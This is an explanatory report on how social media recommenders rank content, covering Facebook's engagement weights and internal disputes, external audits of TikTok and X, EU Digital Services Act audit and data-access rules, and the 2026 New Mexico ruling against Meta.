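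The staff then proposed extending the change to other kinds of posts. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, wrote after a meeting in April 2020 that Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Nick Clegg, then a Facebook vice president, defended such decisions in general terms in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), arguing that some of the researchers' ideas have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits.

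The fix applied only to political and health posts, so it worked only where software could recognise them. In Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, staff noted that the classifier for political content missed a lot of it in many countries at risk of violence. They planned to test removing the downstream share prediction for all posts in those countries for one month. But they intended this only for crises, and would judge it partly by its effect on MSI and on sessions, the number of times people opened Facebook.

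The dispute over the "angry" reaction lasted longer. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, trace its weight over three years:

| Date | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that Facebook gave all five new reactions the same extra weight and did not single out anger. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping "like", so it signalled a stronger response. It also tended to set high weights on new features that it wanted people to adopt.

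By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic posts and anti-vaccine content. Managers still rejected proposals that year to give anger a lower weight than other emotions. Some employees also defended anger, saying that protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on it. The decision eventually changed because of research showing that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. Staff also asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

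After the weight of the "angry" reaction fell to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. Activity probably held steady because angry reactions made up a small share of the total points. In 2020 people clicked "angry" about 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion times for "love" and 63 billion for "like". Even at five points per reaction and one per like, angry reactions would have been worth only about 2 billion points, against 55 billion for love and 63 billion for likes. They mattered mainly on the relatively few posts where they were concentrated.

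Another correction did reduce use. Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and demoted those posts. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the first version reduced objectionable content but also how often users opened Facebook. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable content in people's feeds but didn't reduce how often they opened Facebook, and the company approved it. A company spokesman said Facebook never decides a News Feed change solely on its effect on time spent.

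### When the measure of success is part of the problem

Facebook used its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric both to rank posts and to judge changes to the ranking, so a change that reduced harmful interactions could be judged a failure because it lowered MSI. Suppose hostile arguments supply 10% of all MSI points, and a new ranking halves the number of these arguments. If no other interactions replace them, MSI falls by 5%, even if everyone is glad to see fewer arguments.

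Facebook could have corrected the measure first, and it eventually tried to. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* describes a document with a plan to stop bullying and engagement bait from counting towards MSI. In 2020 the company also stopped counting single-character comments, each of which had counted as much as 15 likes.

A company may also keep using a measure after the reason for adopting it is gone. In April 2018, Facebook found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily users of its Android app in India. By September it was giving more weight to video in 11 countries. Metz reports that in early 2019 its ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased sessions. Yet a year later, Stepanov's proposal was stopped because it might reduce MSI.

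### Parts that depend on each other

Large platforms divide ranking among many teams, and one team's change can defeat another's. At Facebook, some engineers boosted posts while others demoted them. A typical demotion halved a post's score, which usually pushed it far down the feed because the average post scored a few hundred. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Such a post still had 500 million points after a demotion, so it stayed at the top.

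The demotion failed on the posts with the greatest reach, even though it did what its designers had specified and would have passed a test on ordinary posts. Live video made the problem worse because Facebook had at times given it up to 600 times the usual weight to encourage streaming. The company cut the limit to 60 times only after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

Models also depend on each other through their training data. Suppose a platform gives 1% of users a new ranking that favours informative articles. If the model learns from everyone's behaviour, 99% of its examples come from people using the old feed, who rarely saw such articles. It will be bad at predicting who might enjoy them, so the new feed may perform worse in the test than it would after a full launch.

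The test can also improve the old ranking. When people in the test group read the articles, the old model uses their data to make better predictions about articles, which makes the two rankings look more alike. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and Peng, 2023) calls the resulting error "symbiosis bias" and reports finding it in a large test on a global recommender system. Engineers can train each model only on its own group's data, but in this example the new model would then have a hundredth of the data to learn from. They can also test on larger groups, but that exposes more people to a ranking that may turn out badly.

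Short tests add another bias because use of a platform can fall for weeks after an improvement and then recover, as happened when YouTube demoted sensational videos.

### People who depend on the old ranking

Publishers and political parties build their work around a ranking, so changing it can hurt them even if the change helps readers. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed and by 53% at Topix, a site known for local forums. More than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that the 2018 change was the final straw after years of shifting policies.

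Those who adapted to the ranking then had a stake in keeping it. A political party that has hired people who are good at attacks won't switch to patient explanations as soon as a ranking weight changes. Until it does, the recommender has to choose from the posts that the old ranking encouraged, so the early results of a correction may understate its eventual benefit.

Some of the people affected are also powerful. Republican leaders met Facebook executives in June 2018 to complain about the new ranking. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), one concern about proposals to reduce division was that some would have affected conservative users and publishers more than others. Facebook also had a classifier for "hate bait", posts that don't break the rules but attract many hateful comments. It applied the classifier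 to groups but not to the pages that publishers use. Employees told Roose and colleagues that the policy team wanted to avoid hitting right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, denied this and said that the classifier could punish publishers for their followers' comments, or let opponents sabotage a page by filling it with abuse. His objection is sound whatever the motive was, because a page can't control who comments on it.

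### Bonuses, advertising and rivals

Employees may also have a financial interest in keeping the old measure. Haugen told the US Senate in 2021 that Facebook tied bonuses to MSI and that anyone who reduced it would therefore cost colleagues money. The Nation Thailand's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen tells lawmakers that meaningful reform is necessary* (2021) reported that company representatives declined to answer when asked whether this was true. In written answers to the Senate, Meta (2023) said that its assessment of employees "does not turn on any single goal or metric" and also considers safety and objectionable content. Facebook had announced in 2019 that bonuses would depend partly on progress against problems such as misinformation (Lev-Ram, 2019, *Facebook’s Employee Bonuses Now Hinge on ‘Social’ Progress*).

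Meta's answer doesn't fully contradict Haugen's claim. Employees whose bonuses depend on several goals still have a reason to avoid a change that hurts one of those goals, especially if the harm shows up within two weeks and the benefit to society is hard to measure.

The whole company faces similar pressure. Advertising brought in nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion in revenue in 2020, and the company warns investors in its financial filings that a fall in engagement could seriously harm the business. In February 2022 its market value dropped by hundreds of billions of dollars after reports that its number of active users had fallen for the first time. A company that accepts fewer sessions to make its platform more civil can't be sure its rivals will do the same.

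A new value has to compete with commercial goals besides engagement. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) lists fifteen objectives that may lead a platform away from independent advice, including creating space for advertisements, promoting its own products and learning users' preferences. Facebook's boost for live video served one such goal, the adoption of a new feature. Anyone who proposed removing the boost would have had to persuade the live video team as well as the feed team.

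### Learned rankers and written instructions

Facebook's engineers could find the number that boosted posts for provoking anger and set it to zero. Newer rankers have fewer numbers that engineers can adjust this way, because a model learns which features of a post matter. X has removed its hand-built features and most of its special rules, but it still combines the model's predictions using published weights. Its engineers can therefore make replies count for less, but they can no longer look up which features of a post lead the model to predict a reply.

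If a company trained a single model to rank posts directly by their effect on return visits, there would be no separate weight on replies for engineers to lower. To reduce hostility, engineers would have to change the training objective, remove examples from the training data or subtract a penalty after the model had ranked the posts. The penalty is the easiest to add and check. But if the model keeps learning from return visits, it may start to favour hostile posts that the penalty misses.

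Language models also make it easier to build classifiers. Stray and colleagues noted in 2021 that building one took months or years, but Jia's and Jahanbakhsh's teams later got useful labels by giving a language model written instructions. An engineer can now revise a definition of hostility by editing a paragraph. This could help most in countries where Facebook's political classifier had poor coverage, if the model understands the local language and politics well enough.

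Written instructions wouldn't have removed the main obstacles at Facebook, though. Reducing the weight of the angry reaction or of downstream MSI required no new classifier, and one employee had called the change to reactions an easy fix. Managers still took more than a year to accept the change to the angry reaction, and they refused to extend the reduction in downstream MSI. A company that can describe a value in plain English still has to decide how much usage it will give up for that value and test whether the model applies the description as intended.

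### Changes that lasted and changes that didn't

Some changes to running recommenders have lasted. A year after Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, it was still zero. Facebook stopped recommending political groups to Americans as a temporary measure in 2020, then made the policy permanent and extended it worldwide in 2021.

Facebook reversed other changes within months. After the November 2020 election, it gave more weight to a score for the quality of news publishers, which made CNN and NPR more visible and partisan pages on both the right and the left less visible. Some employees asked to keep this "nicer news feed", but Rosen said the company had never planned to make the change permanent. In its memo to staff, Facebook argued that its emergency measures as a whole were blunt and had suppressed many ordinary posts, giving the example of a limit on live videos that might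 be about the election. That is a good reason to lift the limit on live video, but a weaker reason to stop favoring reliable publishers.

Meta took longer to reverse its policy on political content. In 2021 Facebook began reducing political content in the feed, citing user surveys, and put less weight on how likely people were to comment on it or share it. By early 2025 Meta was recommending political content again. According to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*, Meta also turned off a system that had limited the spread of misinformation in the United States.

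These cases are too few to support a firm rule, but changes seem more likely to last when they do not hurt the company's business. Removing the angry reaction left activity unchanged, and YouTube's demotion of sensational videos eventually increased viewing. The measures that Meta withdrew affected politics and news, where any setting angers somebody with influence. Withdrawing them was also technically simple, because a later manager can remove a value by changing a number, even one that took years of research and argument to add.

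### Would it be easier to start again?

The designers of a new service can choose its goal before anyone's bonus depends on a different one and before publishers depend on its ranking. They can also easily avoid some of Facebook's mistakes, for instance by capping scores so that demotions always work, and by judging changes with a measure that isn't part of the ranking formula.

But a new service has no record of what its users like. Its first model has to rely on simple rules, what people say they want, or data from elsewhere, so its recommendations will probably be worse than those of an established rival. It also needs to attract people whose friends are on other services. Its owners may therefore feel more pressure to increase use than a company with billions of users, and the easiest data to collect will be clicks and viewing time.

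Starting with good intentions doesn't guarantee a good proxy either. Facebook began its 2018 change with a stated value, a large survey and several trial versions, yet the change still rewarded arguments between strangers. Its staff later learned that people in Myanmar take a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change, told Metz that people there also used Facebook more for news than to keep up with friends. A service that starts with users in one country can't discover such differences before it expands, and by then it will have publishers, advertisers and employees who depend on its original weights.

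## How can outsiders check what a recommender promotes?

Outsiders know how Facebook weighted comments and angry reactions mainly because an employee leaked documents. Without a leak, they need an audit, which is a structured test of what a system does, run by independent researchers or an appointed firm. Auditors usually see only the resulting feeds, not how the system ranks items, and each feed depends partly on the user's past activity.

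### Automated test accounts

Researchers can open their own accounts, give each one a fixed pattern of behaviour and record what the platform recommends. They choose each account's age, location and interests, so they can test situations in which it would be wrong to place a real child.

For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a researcher set up three TikTok accounts in France for invented 13-year-olds, two girls and a boy. For three to four hours, the researcher watched each video about sadness or mental health twice and skipped everything else. Sad videos appeared within five minutes, before the researcher had signalled any preference. After 15 to 20 minutes, almost every video was about mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. Two of the accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and all three did within three hours.

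The team then replayed parts of one account's viewing history on ten new accounts and collected 201 recommendations for each, without reacting to them. Almost 13% of the recommendations were sad when sad videos that the account had watched made up 4.9% of the history, and 16% were sad when they made up 7.6%. Videos about self-harm increased less. Each percentage comes from only two accounts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

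TikTok objected that the researchers designed the experiment to reach a predetermined result, "with no regard for how real people use TikTok". The company also said that 95% of the videos shown to the automated accounts were unrelated to self-harm, and that it removes nine in ten rule-breaking videos before anyone sees them, according to Northeastern University's *TikTok still delivering self-harm and suicidal content in France, Northeastern research finds*.

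The 95% figure leaves out the sad videos, which were the main finding, and most of those probably break no rule. The objection to the experiment's design is stronger, because the accounts skipped everything except mental health videos, and any recommender that learns from watch time would have shown them more. The experiment also can't show how many real teenagers get such a feed.

It does test a safeguard, though. TikTok said in a 2024 risk report that its measures aim to avoid showing users concentrated content about sadness, but Amnesty International found no sign that they worked. In November 2026, the European Commission provisionally reached a similar view of the feed (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

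### Why test accounts behave unlike people

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), a study of TikTok's controls using test accounts, warns that real users may not focus on one topic or reject one as persistently as those accounts did.

Real people also watch videos differently from test accounts. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues programmed their standard test account to watch each video to the end or for two minutes, whichever came first. The paper cites research by Zannettou and colleagues showing that real users don't finish most of the videos they start. Still, test accounts and real users' histories can give similar results. Vombatkere and colleagues, whom the paper also cites, used both and found that likes, follows and watch time affected recommendations about as much as an earlier study using only test accounts had suggested.

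Platforms may also treat test accounts differently. When Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data from TikTok, they found signs that the recommender had ignored likes and follows in some tests. An auditor who didn't check this data might conclude that likes have little influence on TikTok's feed. Platforms also suspend accounts they recognise as automated. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), only 323 of 567 test runs were usable, partly because of suspensions and lost internet connections.

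Audit results also go out of date. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months repeating audits that other teams had done up to three and a half years earlier. The earlier teams had found that following an account influenced TikTok's feed most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watch time did. TikTok may have changed its ranking, or the results may differ because following didn't seem to work on its website, even for ordinary accounts. Changing how the researchers measured personalization could also reverse a finding.

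Language models can make test accounts behave more like people. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the 2024 US election. They gave each account one of 14 personas based on census data and political surveys. A language model decided, in character, whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Across more than 200,000 post views, the algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarizing, political and right-leaning content than the chronological one, but it did not significantly amplify left-leaning content. The model's imitation of a conservative retiree, for example, may still be a caricature, so the study is better evidence of how X responds to certain behaviour than of what real conservatives see.

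### Separating the system's choice from the user's

A viewing history can't show how much of a feed results from the user's own choices, because what people watch and what they are recommended influence each other.

Outsiders can compare the recommended feed with another feed for the same account, such as the chronological feeds that Milli and colleagues used on Twitter and Morosini and colleagues used on X. The comparison holds the list of followed accounts constant, although the algorithm may have suggested some of those accounts earlier.

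Researchers can also compare test accounts, as in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023). Several bots first watch the same sequence of videos, so that YouTube has the same information about each. One bot then continues with the videos a user chose, while the others pick from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. If 40% of the videos on the user's path were partisan, compared with 25% for the bots following recommendations, the user's choices would account for the extra 15 percentage points. If the bots' figure were 50%, the user's choices would have made the partisan share 10 percentage points lower than following the recommendations would have.

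The other solution is a randomised experiment. Researchers randomly choose whose feeds to alter, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, and any later difference between them must come from the change or from chance.

Morosini and colleagues applied this to the profiles of their accounts. Some accounts with the same persona differed only in the age, gender or location that X could see:

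effect of age = average result with the new age − average result with the original age

Averaged over all personas, these changes mostly had no clear effect. Individual personas showed about twice as many significant effects as chance alone would produce. This suggests that X responds to these details for some kinds of user, although about half of those effects could be due to chance.

### Data that users donate

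People in the EU can ask a platform for a copy of the data it holds about them and give it to researchers. According to *AutoLike* (2025), Zannettou and colleagues collected such data from 347 TikTok users to study how often people press "like" and how much of each video they watch.

Donated data show what real people saw and did, which test accounts can't. But researchers can't use them to test what TikTok would have recommended if a user had skipped her first dieting video. People who donate their data may also differ from those who don't, and the platform decides what to include in the file that users download. When Amnesty International's partners downloaded the histories of their automated accounts, 10–15% of the videos the accounts had watched were missing, and the researchers couldn't determine why.

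### Browser extensions

A browser extension can record a feed as it appears on the user's screen, so researchers don't have to rely on data from the company. It can also reorder the feed, as in the reranking trials on X, Facebook and Reddit.

Browser extensions miss what people see in phone apps, and an extension that only reorders posts can't show what the platform left out before sending the feed. Researchers also have to persuade people to install software that monitors their browsing. This limits the number of participants, and measuring changes in attitudes requires many participants.

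### How many people an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a new ranking makes people 1.5 points warmer towards the other party on a feeling thermometer. People's answers vary widely, so assume a standard deviation of 25 points. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of that size (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. The usual formula is:

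people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With these numbers, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × (25 ÷ 1.5)², or about 4,400 people in each group. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people.

Asking the same question before the trial reduces the number of people needed. Much of the variation in answers comes from some people always answering more warmly than others, and a baseline answer lets the auditor adjust for that. If the correlation between people's answers before and after is r, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − r².

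| Correlation with baseline answer | People needed per group to detect 1.5 points | Smallest effect that 100 people per group can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 4,400 | 9.9 points |
| 0.5 | 3,300 | 8.6 points |
| 0.7 | 2,200 | 7.1 points |
| 0.8 | 1,600 | 5.9 points |
| 0.9 | 830 | 4.3 points |

Even with an excellent baseline, an audit with 100 people in each group would usually miss effects of the size the reranking trials found. The ranking could still be changing people's scores by several points even if the audit found nothing. Any significant effect it did find would probably be overestimated, because only a large estimate can reach significance in such a small audit.

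The ten-day demotion experiment on X had a standard error of about 1 point. It therefore had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect was about 2.8 points or more, which is larger than the reported effect.

Small audits are better suited to measuring what a feed contains. If every tweet were independent, about 380 political tweets from each feed would give an audit an 80% chance of detecting the difference in anger that Milli and colleagues found on Twitter (52% against 62%). A real audit would need more because tweets in one person's feed resemble each other, but a few hundred volunteers could supply them.

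### Platform data and Article 40

A platform has records of what every user saw, including on phones, and can run much larger randomised tests than outsiders can. But a company that cooperates voluntarily, as Meta did with academics during the 2020 US election, can choose which questions to allow.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to get such data. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and needs it to study a "systemic risk", such as a threat to elections or children. If the regulator approves, it requires the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing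 it would endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers can ask the platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts.

The detailed rules for non-public data took effect only on 29 October 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found no negative opinions on Article 40, but also that platforms had received no requests from vetted researchers during the period, so auditors were approving procedures that nobody had used. Auditors gave no opinion on several social media platforms because the European Commission was investigating them.

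Access to platform data is not easy to get. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi have published an account of their rejected request, which the DSA Observatory's *Two Stories of DSA Data (Non)-Access from an NGO perspective* lists alongside other reports on access. Even successful applicants get only records and cannot change a feed, so it is still difficult to separate the system's choices from the user's. Results from a platform's own randomised tests would help more than browsing histories alone.

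### Code and internal documents

Published code can show what engineers designed the software to favour, but not what a trained model predicts, so nobody can tell from X's published code how many angry posts end up in a feed.

Internal documents can show more because they may include the results of experiments, as Facebook's did. But when documents are leaked, outsiders see only what the leaker chose to copy, often years later. A regulator or court that can demand documents doesn't have to wait for a leak, but it has to know what to ask for.

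### Yearly audits under Article 37

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the same very large services to hire an independent auditor at least once a year, at their own expense, and give the auditor access to all relevant data. For each legal obligation, the auditor issues an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative, and recommends changes where the opinion isn't fully positive. The company then explains what it has changed, or why it hasn't made a recommended change, and publishes the reports. In August 2025, Google's auditor, Ernst & Young, finished its second round of audits, which covered the year to the end of May.

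The results for recommenders in that second round were good on paper. KPMG, which also audits platforms under the Act, counted these opinions across 23 services:

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the recommender's main parameters | 70% | 30% | – |
| Explain which criteria matter most and why | 75% | 25% | – |
| Let users change the available options | 80% | 20% | – |
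| Offer a feed not based on profiling | 77% | 18% | 5% |

None of the opinions on these obligations was negative, compared with 13–25% a year earlier. Many services still gave too little detail about how they weighted their parameters. But even a fully positive opinion means only that a service explained its ranking and offered a choice, not that the ranking is safe.

Auditors also differed in how they checked the choice. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four reports from the first round, in 2024. YouTube's auditor compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings affected them, but didn't report by how much. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditor confirmed that users could find and change the option. TikTok's auditor said it couldn't establish whether the options had worked properly throughout the year,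 because it lacked evidence about all the changes to the recommender. TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, even though the evidence for the other platforms' positive conclusions was no stronger.

An audit can confirm that a platform offers a required option without establishing whether the option works. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook's option for a feed without profiling didn't stay on. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, points out that the auditor, EY, didn't mention this, and attributes the omission to EY's failure to define what an effective choice would require. EY's agreement with Meta excluded opinions on how to interpret the law. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give "any form of assurance" on the design or operation of the algorithms.

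The Act also requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from their recommenders. Audits of these duties could reveal the most about harm, but *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that first-round auditors mostly checked whether companies had the right procedures and paperwork. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative opinions on these duties. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on matters that the European Commission was investigating.

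Auditors have some reasons for caution, since the law sets no benchmark for how much risk is too much and the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. An industry group that includes the main auditing firms therefore advises them to withhold conclusions in many such cases. But the audits then offer the fewest conclusions where regulators suspect a problem, and Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that permits auditors to withhold them. Auditors can judge a design when they want to, and in the second round one gave a platform a negative opinion partly because of its infinite scroll.

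The companies' own risk reports have a similar weakness. The civil society groups Liberties and EPD found that second-round reports listed many safeguards but gave no baselines or amplification rates, so outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards worked. Companies began publishing the third round in late 2026. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), most companies now compare their child protection with the Commission's guidelines, but the reports still don't address whether users are safe.

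Solarova and colleagues propose that appointed auditors also use test accounts. An auditor with access to TikTok's records could then check whether the recommender had registered a test account's likes, which academics could only infer. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants common standards because the outcome now depends on which firm does the audit and how it defines key terms. Overly rigid standards might not suit different platforms or keep up with new kinds of ranking, but a few shared measures would at least make results comparable from year to year.

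### What an audit of stated values would need

A platform can explain its main parameters without saying what it wants them to achieve. Before anyone can audit its values, someone has to get it to state an objective specific enough to test. An auditor can test "Political posts in our feed will be no more hostile than those in a chronological feed", but "We support healthy conversation" is too vague.

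The auditor then needs a measure that isn't part of the ranking formula, such as the share of political posts that independent raters judge hostile. The auditor should choose the measure before seeing the data, since Mosnar and colleagues found that a different measure could change the conclusion. Separate results for each language and political side would show whether the average hides a group that is worse off.

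Outsiders need a baseline, such as a chronological feed, to interpret a figure for how much hostile content a recommender shows. Milli and colleagues found that 46% of political tweets in Twitter's engagement feed were hostile, compared with 38% in the chronological feed. Under the hypothetical objective above, Twitter would have missed its target by eight percentage points.

Finally, the company has to publish the result even if it fails the test, with the number of feeds, the dates and the margin of error. A confidential auditor, such as the one in Meta's settlement, can press a company to improve, but outsiders can't check the auditor's work. Because platforms often change their rankings, the auditor would also have to repeat the test. If the next year's figures were 41% and 38%, users could see that the feed had improved but that the company still hadn't done what it promised.

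## Can a court order a redesign after harm has been shown?

An auditor who shows that a platform has broken a promise can't force it to change, but a court can order changes. In August 2026 a judge in New Mexico ruled that Facebook and Instagram had contributed to a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers. He ordered their owner, Meta, to limit how long minors use them, hide like counts and pay for treatment, but refused to order any change to the ranking.

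### Two trials in New Mexico

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, split the case in two. A jury first decided whether Meta had broken a consumer protection law by misleading people about the risks of its platforms. Biedscheid then decided whether the platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category for activities that harm a whole community, such as polluting a river.

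The jury found against Meta on 24 March 2026. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the jurors had to count the people under 18 in the state who used the platforms because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. They counted 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, $375 million in total. The state had asked for $2 billion, according to Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026).

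Biedscheid ruled against Meta on the nuisance claim on 6 August. Meta's lawyers had compared its platforms to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may make the owner stop the pollution but may not close the factory or interfere with what it produces. Biedscheid accepted the comparison, treating the posts and advertisements as the factory's product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution. In *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*, Lubin (2026), who was an expert witness in the case, calls the ruling the first finding that a social media platform had caused a public nuisance.

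Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, in addition to the jury's penalty. Of that, $420 million is for treatment, and most of the rest is for screening and prevention. A witness for the state had proposed a 15-year programme, but Biedscheid allowed five years because a longer programme would treat harms that don't exist yet. He reduced the sum further because other social media companies share the responsibility.

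He also ordered Meta to change how its platforms work for users under 18 in New Mexico:

- They may spend no more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined.
- They get no push notifications at night or during school hours, with exceptions such as messages from people they are connected to.
- Like counts stay hidden unless a parent agrees to show them.
- A banner links to safety information at least once a week, and new users see an information screen every day for their first 30 days.

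The time limit comes to three hours a day, so it affects only heavy users. According to Meta's own data, the top 1% of the state's teenagers by time spent on Facebook used it for at least 290 minutes a day, or 145 hours in a 30-day month. They would have to cut their use by more than a third, while a teenager who scrolls for two hours a day would not have to change anything. The same software would still choose what they both see.

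### Why the judge left the ranking alone

Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified before Judge Biedscheid that Meta could optimize for educational goals, give more weight to safety and well-being, ask users more often what they value, and measure value over longer periods. Biedscheid found that recommendations can create harmful feedback loops, and cited a 2023 internal Meta presentation which said that engagement especially drives the ranking for teenagers. Yet the New Mexico First Judicial District Court granted no relief on the design of Meta's algorithms.

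He gave three reasons. The state's requests were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". They would interfere too much with Meta's business, which he compared to putting the factory in receivership. And because they would change how the platforms display people's posts, they would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment.

Biedscheid did not order changes to infinite scroll and autoplay, for similar legal reasons, although he found that they make it very hard for many teenagers to stop using the platforms. He added that Meta's competitors use the same features and weren't in court, so restricting only Meta could unreasonably damage it. In his view, rules for a whole industry have to come from legislatures or regulators.

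The state could have made its request less vague. Elsewhere in the order, Biedscheid requires Meta to improve its detection of new child abuse images by at least 5% over the five years, from a baseline Meta must report within 30 days. A ranking target could be just as precise. For example, the state could have asked that, among the 5% of minors who see the most dieting videos, such videos make up on average no more than 10 of every 100 they see. An auditor could check that, but the legal objection would remain because the target depends on what the videos are about.

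The judge refused to appoint a monitor for much the same reason. A monitor at a real factory measures known pollutants against a set limit, but this one would have had to choose both the pollutants and the limit. Meta must instead report to the court every six months, and the state can ask for further measures if Meta does not comply.

The order does restrict one kind of recommendation, Meta's suggestions of accounts to follow. According to an internal document from 2019, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. Biedscheid barred Meta from recommending a minor's account to any adult who isn't already connected to the child. Like the filters that remove ineligible posts before scoring, this ban applies no matter how likely the adult is to follow the account.

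A ban like this can prevent harm from a single recommendation, but not harm that builds up over many dieting videos. Preventing that cumulative harm means changing what the ranking favours, which Biedscheid wasn't willing to order.

### Section 230

Under Section 230, a federal law from 1996, a service may not "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. Someone who sues a newspaper over a libellous letter can argue that the newspaper chose to print it, but Section 230 generally rules out that argument against websites. If a video harms a child, her parents can usually sue whoever made it, but not the platform for hosting it.

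Plaintiffs have therefore started suing over design. Courts ask whether the duty that a company allegedly broke comes from its role as a publisher. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court relied on three earlier cases from other courts:

- Snapchat offered a filter that displayed a user's speed, along with a system of rewards. A federal appeals court let a lawsuit proceed over the claim that this encouraged dangerous behaviour.
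- Nevada's highest court let the state sue TikTok over features allegedly meant to keep young users on the app for as long as possible.
- TikTok's algorithm promoted a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died trying it. A federal appeals court ruled that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 didn't cover it.

The Snapchat case fits the distinction between design and content best, because the company made the filter itself. The distinction is harder to apply to a feed. Infinite scroll is a design feature, but it only keeps people scrolling if there are posts to see. Someone who blames the scrolling is therefore partly blaming the posts, which other people wrote.

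Biedscheid let the nuisance claim proceed because it concerned features rather than posts, then declined to order changes to several of those features because they were too closely tied to posts. These positions are compatible if a court can hold a company responsible for a combination of features and misleading statements without having the power to rewrite every part of it. But Meta could use the second position against the first on appeal, arguing that a court that treats ranking as publishing when it chooses a remedy must also do so when it decides who is responsible.

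Torrez considers the federal laws that limited the ruling outdated, according to KANW (2026), a New Mexico public radio station. Congress could amend Section 230 by an ordinary vote, but it can't repeal the First Amendment that way.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits what the government, including the courts, can do about speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. If a court holds that a recommendation is the platform's own speech, as in the Blackout Challenge case, the platform loses Section 230 protection but can claim First Amendment protection.

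The justices left open whether this applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A platform acts more like an editor when it demotes insults because it values civility than when it shows people whatever they tend to click on. Building values into a ranking may therefore give a company stronger protection against government regulation than ranking purely by engagement would. Few large feeds rank purely by engagement, since most also demote some kinds of post on principle.

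Courts are especially suspicious of rules that depend on what speech is about or which opinion it expresses. This rules out many remedies with the best evidence. In the trial on X, demoting hostile political posts made people slightly warmer towards their opponents, but an order to do the same would require officials to define political hostility. A limit on hours and a chronological feed are safer for a court to order because neither depends on what anyone posts. But moving people to a chronological feed in 2020 had no detectable effect on polarization and showed them more untrustworthy content.

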